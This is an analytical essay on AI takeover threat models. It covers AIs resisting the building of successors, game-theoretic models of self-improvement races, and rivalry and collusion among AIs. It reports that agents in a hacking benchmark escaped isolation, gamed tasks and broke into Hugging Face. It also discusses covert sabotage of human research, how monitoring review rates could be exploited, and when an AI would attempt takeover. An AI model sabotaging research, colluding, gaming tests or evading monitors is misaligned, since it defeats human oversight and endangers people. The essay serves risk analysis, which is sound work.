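In reply to the main objection, Salib argues that AIs could collectively resist improvement even though humans have failed to, because AIs could cooperate in two ways that people cannot. They might show one another their code, so each could check what the others planned to do, although this works only if they can understand the code. Exact copies can also partly infer one another's plans.

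His other reason is that a handful of AIs should find it easier to agree than the several dozen human laboratories that can advance machine learning, which are spread over the world and often barred from talking to each other. When he wrote, no known AI could improve itself. The first one that could would be alone, with perhaps a few others close behind.

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim also hopes that AIs might succeed where people have failed. He thinks humanity could stop building more capable systems but probably won't, and that AIs may differ from people in their ability or incentive to coordinate. His post is partly an appeal to the AIs themselves, in case they are more willing to listen.

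The weaker part of this case is the assumption that only a few AIs would need to coordinate. Tens of thousands of agents already work at Anthropic alone. They may mostly be copies of a few models, which Salib thinks makes coordination easier, but other companies train other models. Salib also expects that humans would keep making capable AIs after the first few had agreed to stop, and that the agreement could then break down as the number of possible defectors grew.

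To prevent this, Salib suggests, the AIs might also stop humans from improving AI by covertly sabotaging their research. They would do so because a stronger misaligned AI could endanger or replace them. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save humans from themselves.

For this to work, the interference would have to go unnoticed for a long time in every serious laboratory. Anthropic says that a monitoring system screens every action its agents take before they take it, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews activity afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. A saboteur would benefit from how few transcripts people see, and from how often agents fail for innocent reasons. However, if an agent needs human correction in half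 of its longer tasks, a person is looking at its work fairly often. OpenAI's rising success rates are also hard to reconcile with widespread sabotage now, though they don't rule out an AI that is waiting until it is better at sabotage.

AIs that could permanently stop every laboratory on Earth from building better AI would have taken one of the world's most important decisions away from humans. They would be partway to a takeover without any stronger successor. A constraint that relies on existing AIs having this much power over research may delay superintelligence, but it does not clearly delay takeover.

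AIs might not coordinate at all, because the pressures that make humans race would act on them too. An AI might reason that if it held back, another company's AI would go ahead anyway. Training could also favour wishful thinking. A model that believes its alignment methods will probably work gets more research done than one that often stops to worry, so a company that selects for productive models may end up with complacent ones.

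One reply is that humans race mostly because they disagree about whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would settle the question and so find it easier to stop. Greater capability does seem likely to resolve honest disagreement, but it would do less to correct beliefs that training has rewarded. Agreement about the danger also does not always end a race, as simple game theory shows.

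### Conitzer's game

Conitzer, a game theorist, wrote his paper after an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where people debated whether starting recursive self-improvement is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both do better if neither goes ahead than if both do. Some attendees thought it was not one, so he built a small model to find out when the description fits.

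Two players each decide whether to start self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, and gains nothing from the other's doing so. Each process that starts causes expected damage r to both players. If the risks add up, two processes cause damage 2r. In the opposite extreme, self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, nobody knows which, and so a second process adds no risk to the first. These are the payoffs to one player:

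| Assumption | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and are better off |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Abstaining is always better |
| Risks do not add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Two equilibria |

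When risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. A selfish player therefore starts if r is below 1 and abstains if it is above 1. Both players prefer mutual restraint once r exceeds 1/2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer notes that most people at the event would put r well above 3/2. If they are right and risks add up, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player, and a well-informed one would abstain without a treaty.

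The last row of the table is more troubling. A player does better to abstain if the other abstains (0 against −1/2), but better to join in if the other starts (−1/2 against −3/2), because the damage will come anyway and joining in at least brings the benefit. Both abstaining and both starting are therefore *equilibria*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable material. Each would go without candles if the other did, but if one lights them, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suspects people could drift into the bad equilibrium out of habit, because they have always lit smaller candles without harm.

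If a second process adds no risk and x is the chance that the other player starts, starting is worthwhile when x is greater than 1 − 1/r. With r at 3/2, that threshold is one-third, so a player has to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will abstain before abstaining too, even though both know the danger. Conitzer thinks reality probably lies between his two extremes. At the same r, the bad equilibrium survives as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds as much risk as the first.

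Salib had suggested in a footnote that AI development might have two equilibria of this kind, and that such games are somewhat easier to resolve than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players only need assurance that the others will cooperate, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player has a reason to cheat even if it trusts its partner.

Conitzer's players are companies or countries. If they are AIs, several things change, and not all of the changes favour restraint. Two exact copies that expect to choose alike can ignore the outcomes in which only one of them starts. They only need to compare both starting with neither starting, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4 they would abstain. AIs that can read one another's code might reach a similar result if each abstains only when it sees that the other will.

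An AI's benefit is also less certain than a company's, because it gets one only if its successor shares its goals. If p is again the chance of that, the expected benefit falls from 1 to p. When risks add up, the AI now starts only if p is greater than r, which makes it more cautious than its developer. When they do not, it starts if

x > 1 − p/r

With p at 10 percent and r at 3/2, the AI has to be more than about 93 percent sure that someone else will start. The "other player" includes the AI's own developer and every rival laboratory, so an AI that expected people to build stronger systems whatever it did would already be nearly certain. It would then have reason to join in despite a 90 percent chance of failure. Whether the reluctance Salib describes would persist in this model depends on how much danger the AI's own successor would add to the danger from the one its developer is going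 to build. That extra danger may be small if the AI is almost certain to be replaced anyway.

### Whether AIs could soon align their successors

The reluctance would also end if AIs learned to make stronger systems share their goals. Companies are encouraging them to study a very similar problem. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and many people at the leading companies who worry about safety hope that AI will do much of the work of aligning later AI.

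Agents have done well on at least one problem of this sort. The Next Web reports that AI agents recovered 97 percent of a performance gap in an April 2026 Anthropic demonstration of automated safety research, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent. The agents could measure their progress by that gap, but an AI has no comparable measure of whether to trust its successor. The successor's abilities are easy to test, but a disloyal successor has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises.

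Conitzer doubts that people can hand alignment over to AI completely. Building the AI that will do all later alignment research is the last alignment work humans do, and once that AI runs without human input, the whole system is either aligned with humanity or not. He doubts that people can do this work well without a clear picture of what they are preparing for. In the past two years, leading models have shown several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. He calls relying on automated alignment a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it is better than nothing if self-improvement is going to start anyway.

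Much of this applies to an AI that wants a loyal successor. If it leaves the alignment of later generations to that successor, it has only one chance to align the successor correctly. It has an advantage over humanity in that it can work at machine speed and stay involved for longer. But Conitzer also describes a kind of self-improvement in which the new system thinks in terms its makers cannot follow. Asking them for guidance would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. An AI would also be unable to guide its successor if the step between them were large enough.

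The amount of effort put into safety also matters. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research. The Business Times reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because they count work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. A small share might be enough if alignment needs much less work than the next jump in capability, but nobody has measured how the two compare. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

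An alignment method that reliably gave a successor whatever goals its maker chose would help developers build trustworthy systems. It would also solve the successor problem for a misaligned AI that could use the method first, or secretly. Salib's hope that humans win the race to solve alignment is harder to assess when AIs are doing a growing share of the research for both sides.

### What models choose and what they do

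A few experiments bear on whether today's models would try to pass on their own goals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write all their test questions. It turned blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety into 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, based on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the model being tested is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

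The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters), varying only the training text about AI. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option on 45 percent of questions drawn from articles and similar sources. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31 percent. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9 percent, though these made up only about 1 percent of the training text. On textbook-based questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs still cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while those about misbehaving AIs had no effect.

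Some of the difference remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

These percentages cover all the topics tested, from flattery to power-seeking, and only some of the questions concern successors. They also measure which of two written options a model picks as its prediction of how an "AI assistant" would act. No model in the test built anything, and the successor question left out the option that matters most to Salib, which is not building the successor. The model could choose only whom the successor would serve.

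The experiment is more informative about developers' influence. If a modest change in what a model reads can shift its stated choices this far, developers may be able to train away stated objections to building successors just as easily. Multiple-choice answers cannot show whether such training would change how a far more capable system acted or only what it said.

Conitzer came closer to testing behaviour by asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for a better version, it tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so the experiment did not test whether an AI would build something that could threaten it.

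The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer test of Salib's prediction, since they work every day on systems that may replace them. The companies report that these agents are taking on more of that work and succeeding at it more often. We would expect this if current models lack lasting goals of their own, or do not connect a coding task with their own replacement. Either way, they resemble the tool-like systems that Salib excludes from his prediction.

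## How rivalry between AI systems could hinder or hasten a takeover

An AI that solved the successor problem would still have rival AIs. They make a takeover harder, but they also put each AI under time pressure, which may lead it to attempt a takeover sooner than it otherwise would.

### How rivals might protect people

The simplest protection is that no AI has enough power to win alone. Rivals also have reasons to watch one another. An AI that wants to fill the world with paper clips loses everything if an AI that wants pencils takes over first. It would therefore gain by exposing its rival's plot, and people might trust it more for doing so. People can also use one AI to defend themselves against another. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars.

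In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used AI to defend itself against AI attackers. A swarm of AI agents broke into its systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. The attackers turned out to be models that OpenAI had been evaluating (OpenAI, 2026).

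One developer's AI helped a victim trace an attack by another developer's AI, although the intruders had already got a long way in. People disagree about how far this example generalises. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

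The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more general case for a multipolar world. Suppose each new powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes charge, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good ruler, whereas if many AIs share power, about a tenth of them will share human values. People might also have some influence over the rest, as small states sometimes do by joining alliances.

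This reasoning works only if each AI's chance of sharing human values is largely independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed training method, there might be a 10 percent chance that nearly all the AIs shared human values and a 90 percent chance that almost none did. Having many AIs would then add little protection. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways. More varied systems would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that variety would make it harder to align them all with one method.

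*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation in charge of all advanced AI would be a single point of failure, and would probably test its systems for deception less thoroughly than many competing groups would. The essay also lists dangers of spreading control among many groups. For example, many more groups could launch civilisation-threatening attacks, and there would be a constant risk that one of them would try to take over.

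Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would help much. In Cold Takes, he argues that if AIs have goals different from people's and are willing to work together, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, not how many companies or countries own them. To show how large the total could be, he imagines that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and running it takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then supply 10^16 seconds of its work, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

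Part of Karnofsky's objection holds even if AIs did not work together. If AIs held nearly all the power, a balance of power among them would protect them from one another, but it would protect people only if some of the AIs had a reason to include people.

### What decides whether one system dominates

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term *polarity problem* for the question of how likely one AI is to end up dominant, given that at least one capable, power-seeking AI exists. In their basic model, the leading AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second AI prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, and a finished defence always holds. Let A be the time needed to prepare the attack, D the time needed to prepare the defence, and L the leader's head start. The leader dominates if

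A < L + D

To survive, the second AI has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by more than the length of the lead. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AI is 15 days behind, it finishes its defence on day 18 and survives. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes before it has started. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that with a 15-day lead and a few days' uncertainty about each figure, the leader has only about a 0.3 percent chance of dominating. In another of their examples, the lead is probably months, attack and defence both take days, and the leader's chance is at least 92 percent.

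More rivals make domination harder, because the leader has to beat every one of them. If it had an independent 92 percent chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating all ten would be about 43 percent. Real chances would not be independent, because rivals that ran on similar software might all fall to the same attack. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself before attacking, since a stronger rival might strike while it was preparing.

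The speed of progress has no effect in the basic model, because both AIs take equally long to become capable of attacking or defending. Bostrom concludes that it can matter. Suppose one project leads by six months, and each project needs nine months to go from human level to a sharp speed-up in progress, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the speed-up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pattern of progress could matter if the outcome of a fight depended on the two sides' relative strength. It seems much more likely that relative strength matters than that a defence always holds, however strong the attacker.

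Cotra makes a similar point about AI companies. The leading companies are only months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability. If research at the leading company ran ten times as fast as it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how such a leader might have millions of superintelligent systems working in parallel, with skills in weapons design, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match.

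Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, is more sceptical that an early lead brings dominance. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but did not come to dominate it. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic explosion. Rivals need only enough strength to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate. In the model's terms, Wu expects A to be long and D to be short. The nuclear example supports this for projects that move at the speed of human engineering, but is weaker evidence about attacks that consist mostly of software.

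### How close the leading systems are

No company currently stays ahead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on one broad index of AI ability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's best model scored 50. In the first week of November, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led with 60, according to Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

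Users rate the best models almost equally. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the results of blind votes up to 29 November, in which the best models from Google, Meta and Anthropic were within 20 points of one another and the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leader. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. These votes measure taste more than ability, though, and a model that people like slightly less in conversation might be much worse at hacking.

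The gaps are larger for other kinds of developer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In May, it estimated that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that they were six to seven months behind on hacking in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten. The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index based mostly on private tests, the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12.

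A lead of a few weeks or months is short for a company, but it could be long enough for an AI to carry out an attack. If the attack took days to prepare, a rival seven weeks behind would catch up too late to stop it. The published rankings could also understate the real lead, because a company might keep its most capable model for its own use.

It is harder to establish whether attack or defence is faster, and the evidence from computer security is mixed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them.

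But defenders can also get a head start. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos to the public, selected partners used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. OpenAI now restricts its strongest hacking model, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during tests, to approved security customers. The head start lasts only until attackers have a similar model, and The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that defenders have less time as open models catch up.

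Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. If each side finds one flaw, the flaws will probably differ, so the attacker gets in. A defender that spends enough to find nearly all the flaws should do better. But all this evidence is about breaking into software. Permanently disabling a rival AI with copies in many data centres would be a much bigger job, and nobody knows how long it would take.

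### Why rivals might make an AI act early

According to the "AGI battle royale" argument, rivalry could hasten a takeover. The argument assumes that most advanced AIs will have unlimited goals that conflict. An AI that wants to fill the world with paper clips and one that wants to fill it with pencils cannot both succeed, so each is as dangerous to the other as it is to people. New AIs keep appearing, and developers keep replacing old versions with new ones whose goals may differ. An AI that spends ten years quietly building its strength will therefore face more enemies, and probably stronger ones, than it would today. It may have to strike before it has fixed its own flaws.

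In a simple version of the argument, the AI first has to defeat humanity, with probability P, and then has an equal chance with every other AI of winning the fight that follows. If there are N contenders, counting itself, its overall chance at time t is

P(t) / N(t)

Suppose P is 1 percent and N is one, and the AI's chance of success is P divided by N. If P doubles in a year and N grows by half, waiting a year raises that chance to about 1.3 percent. If N doubles and P grows by half, waiting lowers it to 0.75 percent, so the AI does best by attacking at once, however poor its chances. Slow-improving AIs are therefore the most likely to launch attacks that will almost certainly fail, since they have the least to gain from waiting.

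An AI does not need a crowd of enemies to face this choice. One strong rival, or a developer's plan to replace it, may be enough. As an illustration, suppose a takeover attempt has a 20 percent chance of success now and would have a 60 percent chance in a year, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival or a replacement will end the AI's opportunity before then. Its chance of success if it waits is

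0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Waiting a year gives the AI a 12 percent chance of success, so it acts now. It would wait the full year only if its chance of keeping the opportunity were above one in three. A shorter wait could still make sense, because if its prospects improved steadily and its risk of losing the opportunity were the same every month, waiting a month or two would work about as well as acting at once.

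Without rivals or a replacement, the same AI would wait and then succeed 60 percent of the time. Pressure from them brings its attempt forward by a year but cuts its chance of success to 20 percent. People are safer from that AI, but the next one may face the same choice. If five AIs in turn each made an independent attempt with a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 67 percent, slightly higher than the 60 percent chance for the single AI that waits.

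How bad this is depends on how people respond to the first failed attempt. It might persuade governments to shut down similar systems, which would make each later attempt less likely to work. But even a failed attempt could kill a great many people, especially if the AI's plan relied on an engineered disease or on disabling power grids.

The argument's weakest assumption is that an AI has nothing to lose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that if a failed attack leaves an AI no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile, but a substantial penalty for failure can deter an attack. In the illustration, an AI that expected peaceful coexistence to be worth more than a fifth as much as a takeover would prefer it to acting now. An AI with a modest goal might well value coexistence that highly, particularly if its developers had promised to keep it running.

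Rivals may also agree to share instead of fighting, since a war usually destroys things that both sides want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs could rely on such deals, because each would have reasons to hide its strength, and the leader could break the agreement later, when it was even stronger. This would be less of a problem for AIs that could verify one another's intentions, but that ability would also help them collude against people.

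Rivalry might also prevent any AI from taking over. If one AI came close, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it, and then to do the same with the next AI that came close. An AI that foresaw this would expect an early attempt to fail. It might instead try to slow its rivals down by sabotaging their developers or provoking an incident that made people restrict new AI.

### How rivalry can hurt people without a plot

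Competition can also do harm when no AI is planning a takeover. Cotra's main example is that a company with rivals close behind has less time to check whether its systems are trustworthy. Keeping several companies evenly matched makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but the tighter race makes it more likely that all of them will build misaligned AI. Cotra is therefore more interested in other ways to limit a leading company's power, such as requiring it to sell any model it uses internally and to train its models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to check that it complied.

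Owners may also hand decisions to AI because their rivals have. An army whose officers approve every drone strike could lose to one that lets its drones choose their own targets, so the officers might give up that control even if they thought it unwise. Each side's best choice may leave both worse off, as in some versions of Conitzer's game. If many companies and governments make such choices, humans could gradually lose control.

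AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives a more everyday example, in which competition pushes companies to use AI to find pesticides whose harms are hard to trace. The page also includes the counterargument that nobody knows of a case where this kind of competition came close to destroying humanity. AI might make some races less intense by giving each side better information about where it stands, because a side that knows it will lose has less reason to compete. But if the competitors are power-seeking AIs that cannot make reliable deals, the same information could be dangerous because it gives whichever AI is ahead more reason to attack.

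Countries might also fight over AI before any system could take over. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rapid advances could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes one way this could happen, in which a nuclear-armed state strikes first because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that a rival project is about to gain control of the world.

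If AIs fought each other, people could die even if no AI targeted them, because the AIs would be fighting over the power stations, data centres and factories that people also rely on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such wars were common enough, humanity might be safer with a single AI. In their example, humanity's chance with a single AI is only 10 percent, so a world of many AIs would have to be very violent to be the worse choice. If better training raised that chance to 80 percent, much less violence would make a world of many AIs the worse choice.

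## Whether AI systems would cooperate with one another against humans

A balance of power among AI systems protects people only if the systems do not make a deal at people's expense. For example, an AI that makes paper clips and an AI that makes pencils could agree to get rid of the humans who might switch them both off, and then divide the world's resources.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AIs into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for example by keeping prices high in a market meant to be competitive.

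Some measures that reduce races and wars between AIs also make it easier for AIs to collude in a takeover. Hammond and colleagues list better communication as a research direction for miscoordination, and trust and mutual transparency as ways to help agents reach deals that benefit them all. All of these would also help AIs plot against people.

### Drexler's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that many safety researchers had wrongly assumed that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, and so had neglected the idea of using such systems to check one another. Drexler had in mind systems that answer questions. A developer might ask one AI for a plan and ask several others to look for flaws or deception in it, but this check would be useless if they all colluded.

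Drexler says collusion is easiest when only a few similar AIs have to take part, when they can communicate freely and watch one another over many rounds, and when the plot still works if some of them drop out. It is hard when many different AIs with opposed roles all have to take part, can exchange little information and meet only once. He thinks developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that make collusion hard. A variety of systems will propose better answers than one system, critics with opposed aims catch more mistakes, and a model that starts afresh on each problem gives more stable results.

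Drexler argues only that collusion can be prevented in some arrangements, so he does not accept an example of one that fails as a counterargument. A reader replied that this standard is unhelpful, because developers have to choose between arrangements and need to know which are likely to work. That seems right. Drexler's argument is a good reason to study the question, but it does not show how likely collusion is among the systems companies will actually build.

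In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much cleverer than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that people can make them choose betrayal. The AIs might not even have to talk, since each could estimate how likely the range of AIs it might be dealing with were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. He thinks people could not join such a coalition because they cannot predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

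Another participant objected, as the "battle royale" argument assumes, that AIs with different long-term goals are bound to be enemies, so a coalition would last only until one member could overpower the rest. Yudkowsky endorsed the reply that enemies can still share an interest. Two AIs might both prefer killing all humans and tossing a coin for the universe to giving people time to switch them both off. A deal would be pointless only if every gain for one AI were an equal loss for the other, which is not the case when both could lose to humans. The objector also noted that an AI could ally with humans against another AI, but this works only while humans have enough power to be useful allies.

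Yudkowsky conceded that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people would use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weak AIs to design and build defences in advance, while defenders could still gather far more resources than any future attacker.

Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly describing different systems. Drexler's are confined to tasks that developers choose, while Yudkowsky's are agents with long-term goals and a good understanding of their situation. Rival AIs working throughout the economy would be closer to Yudkowsky's. They would communicate over the internet, because much of the commercial value is there, and deal with one another repeatedly. Drexler's argument is therefore more reassuring about a laboratory that uses several AIs to check an answer than about a world in which rival AIs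 are supposed to police one another.

### What makes a deal easier or harder

The number of parties matters most when one informer can ruin the plot. Suppose each of 20 AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of telling people about it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. With five AIs, it is 59 percent. But if the 20 AIs are copies of three models, and copies always decide alike, there are only three independent decisions and the chance rises to 73 percent. Drexler therefore recommends treating several copies of a model as a single source of information.

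A larger number of AIs can also help the plotters if a takeover needs only some of them and can survive a few refusals, because it is easier to find enough willing members. Rulers who fear a coup often keep their inner circle small for this reason. The advantage depends on how much secrecy the plot needs. If early discovery would stop the plot, every AI may have to stay silent at first, though silence may no longer be necessary once the takeover is under way.

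The plotters also have to trust one another to keep the deal after a takeover, when the strongest may no longer need the others. To see how much trust this requires, suppose control of the whole world is worth 1 to an AI and half of it is worth 0.5. A joint attempt by two AIs succeeds half the time, and the partner honours an equal split with probability h. If failure and betrayal are both worth 0, joining is worth

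0.5 × 0.5 × h = 0.25h

If the AI expects only 0.05 from staying out, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, it joins when it is more than 20 percent sure of its partner. If it expects 0.2 from staying out, it has to be more than 80 percent sure. AIs with poor prospects may therefore join plots with partners they hardly trust. People could make such plots less attractive by giving AIs better prospects.

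Two AIs might commit to cooperating by jointly building a successor that values both their goals and then handing power to it. Neither could cheat later, because neither would be in charge. However, they would first have to work out how to reliably give a successor the goals they intend, and each would have to check that the other had not secretly biased the result. If they cannot do this with one set of goals, they are unlikely to manage it with a negotiated mixture.

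### Cooperation through visible code

Salib's suggestion that AIs could show one another their code would solve the trust problem more directly. Suppose two AIs are each deciding whether to join a plot or report it to people, who reward informers. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | The other AI joins | The other AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| This AI joins | 6 | 0 |
| This AI reports | 8 | 2 |

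This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both AIs report and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would have got 6 if both had joined. Here people benefit from the AIs' failure to cooperate.

The outcome can change if each AI hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program follows the rule "join if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise report". If both AIs use it, both join and each gets 6. An AI that switched to a different program to try to get 8 would get at most 2, because the other program would detect the difference and report. Joining the plot is therefore now an equilibrium, which game theorists call a *program equilibrium*.

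A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle, since one extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to vouch for a successor that reasons as strongly as itself, but here it makes cooperation easier. It implies that two of these flexible programs will each find the proof and cooperate, even if their code is written differently, as long as they use the same proof system and have enough time.

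Cooperation based on reading each other's code works only if each AI can tell from the code what the other will do, and can verify that this is the code that will run and that nobody will change it before the decision. Present neural networks meet none of these conditions. The relevant code is the network's parameters, and nobody can yet predict its choices by reading them. Companies keep the parameters of their best models secret. Even if a rival AI obtained a copy, it could not verify that the developer was still running that version, and the model's behaviour would also depend on its instructions and on what it remembered.

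An AI could run a rival's open-weight model many times to see whether it would cooperate. The results would be evidence but not proof, because the model might recognise the test. Copies of the same model have less need to test each other, so cooperation against humans should appear first among one developer's models.

### The Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the events leading up to the attack on Hugging Face, describes how OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through shared software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July 2026. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

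ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. But the agents mistakenly believed that OpenAI had set up an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and do not seem to have wanted power or even the answers to the test.

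The agents were fairly well organised. One took over the notes of another that had the same task and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, although these sometimes broke down into disputes. They never found a general way to fool the scorer.

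Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which counts against Salib's suggestion that copies of an AI would normally be rivals. But these agents often gave up little. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their working budget left, and argued that those who already expected disqualification had nothing to lose.

The incident is a poor test of whether rivals would cooperate. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The agents had similar tasks, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chance of passing. If only the ten best agents could have passed, sharing a discovery would have lowered an agent's own chance. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents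 in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the message board as legitimate instructions.

It is more informative about Drexler's conditions. Most of the conditions that favour collusion were present, since the agents were similar, met repeatedly, and could carry out the attack without any particular one of them. The developer had relied on restricting communication, which failed. The large number of agents did not prevent collusion either. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

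At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to join, according to an extract from the report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong. The attack continued without it. An AI's refusal protects people only if the plot needs that AI or if the AI also raises the alarm.

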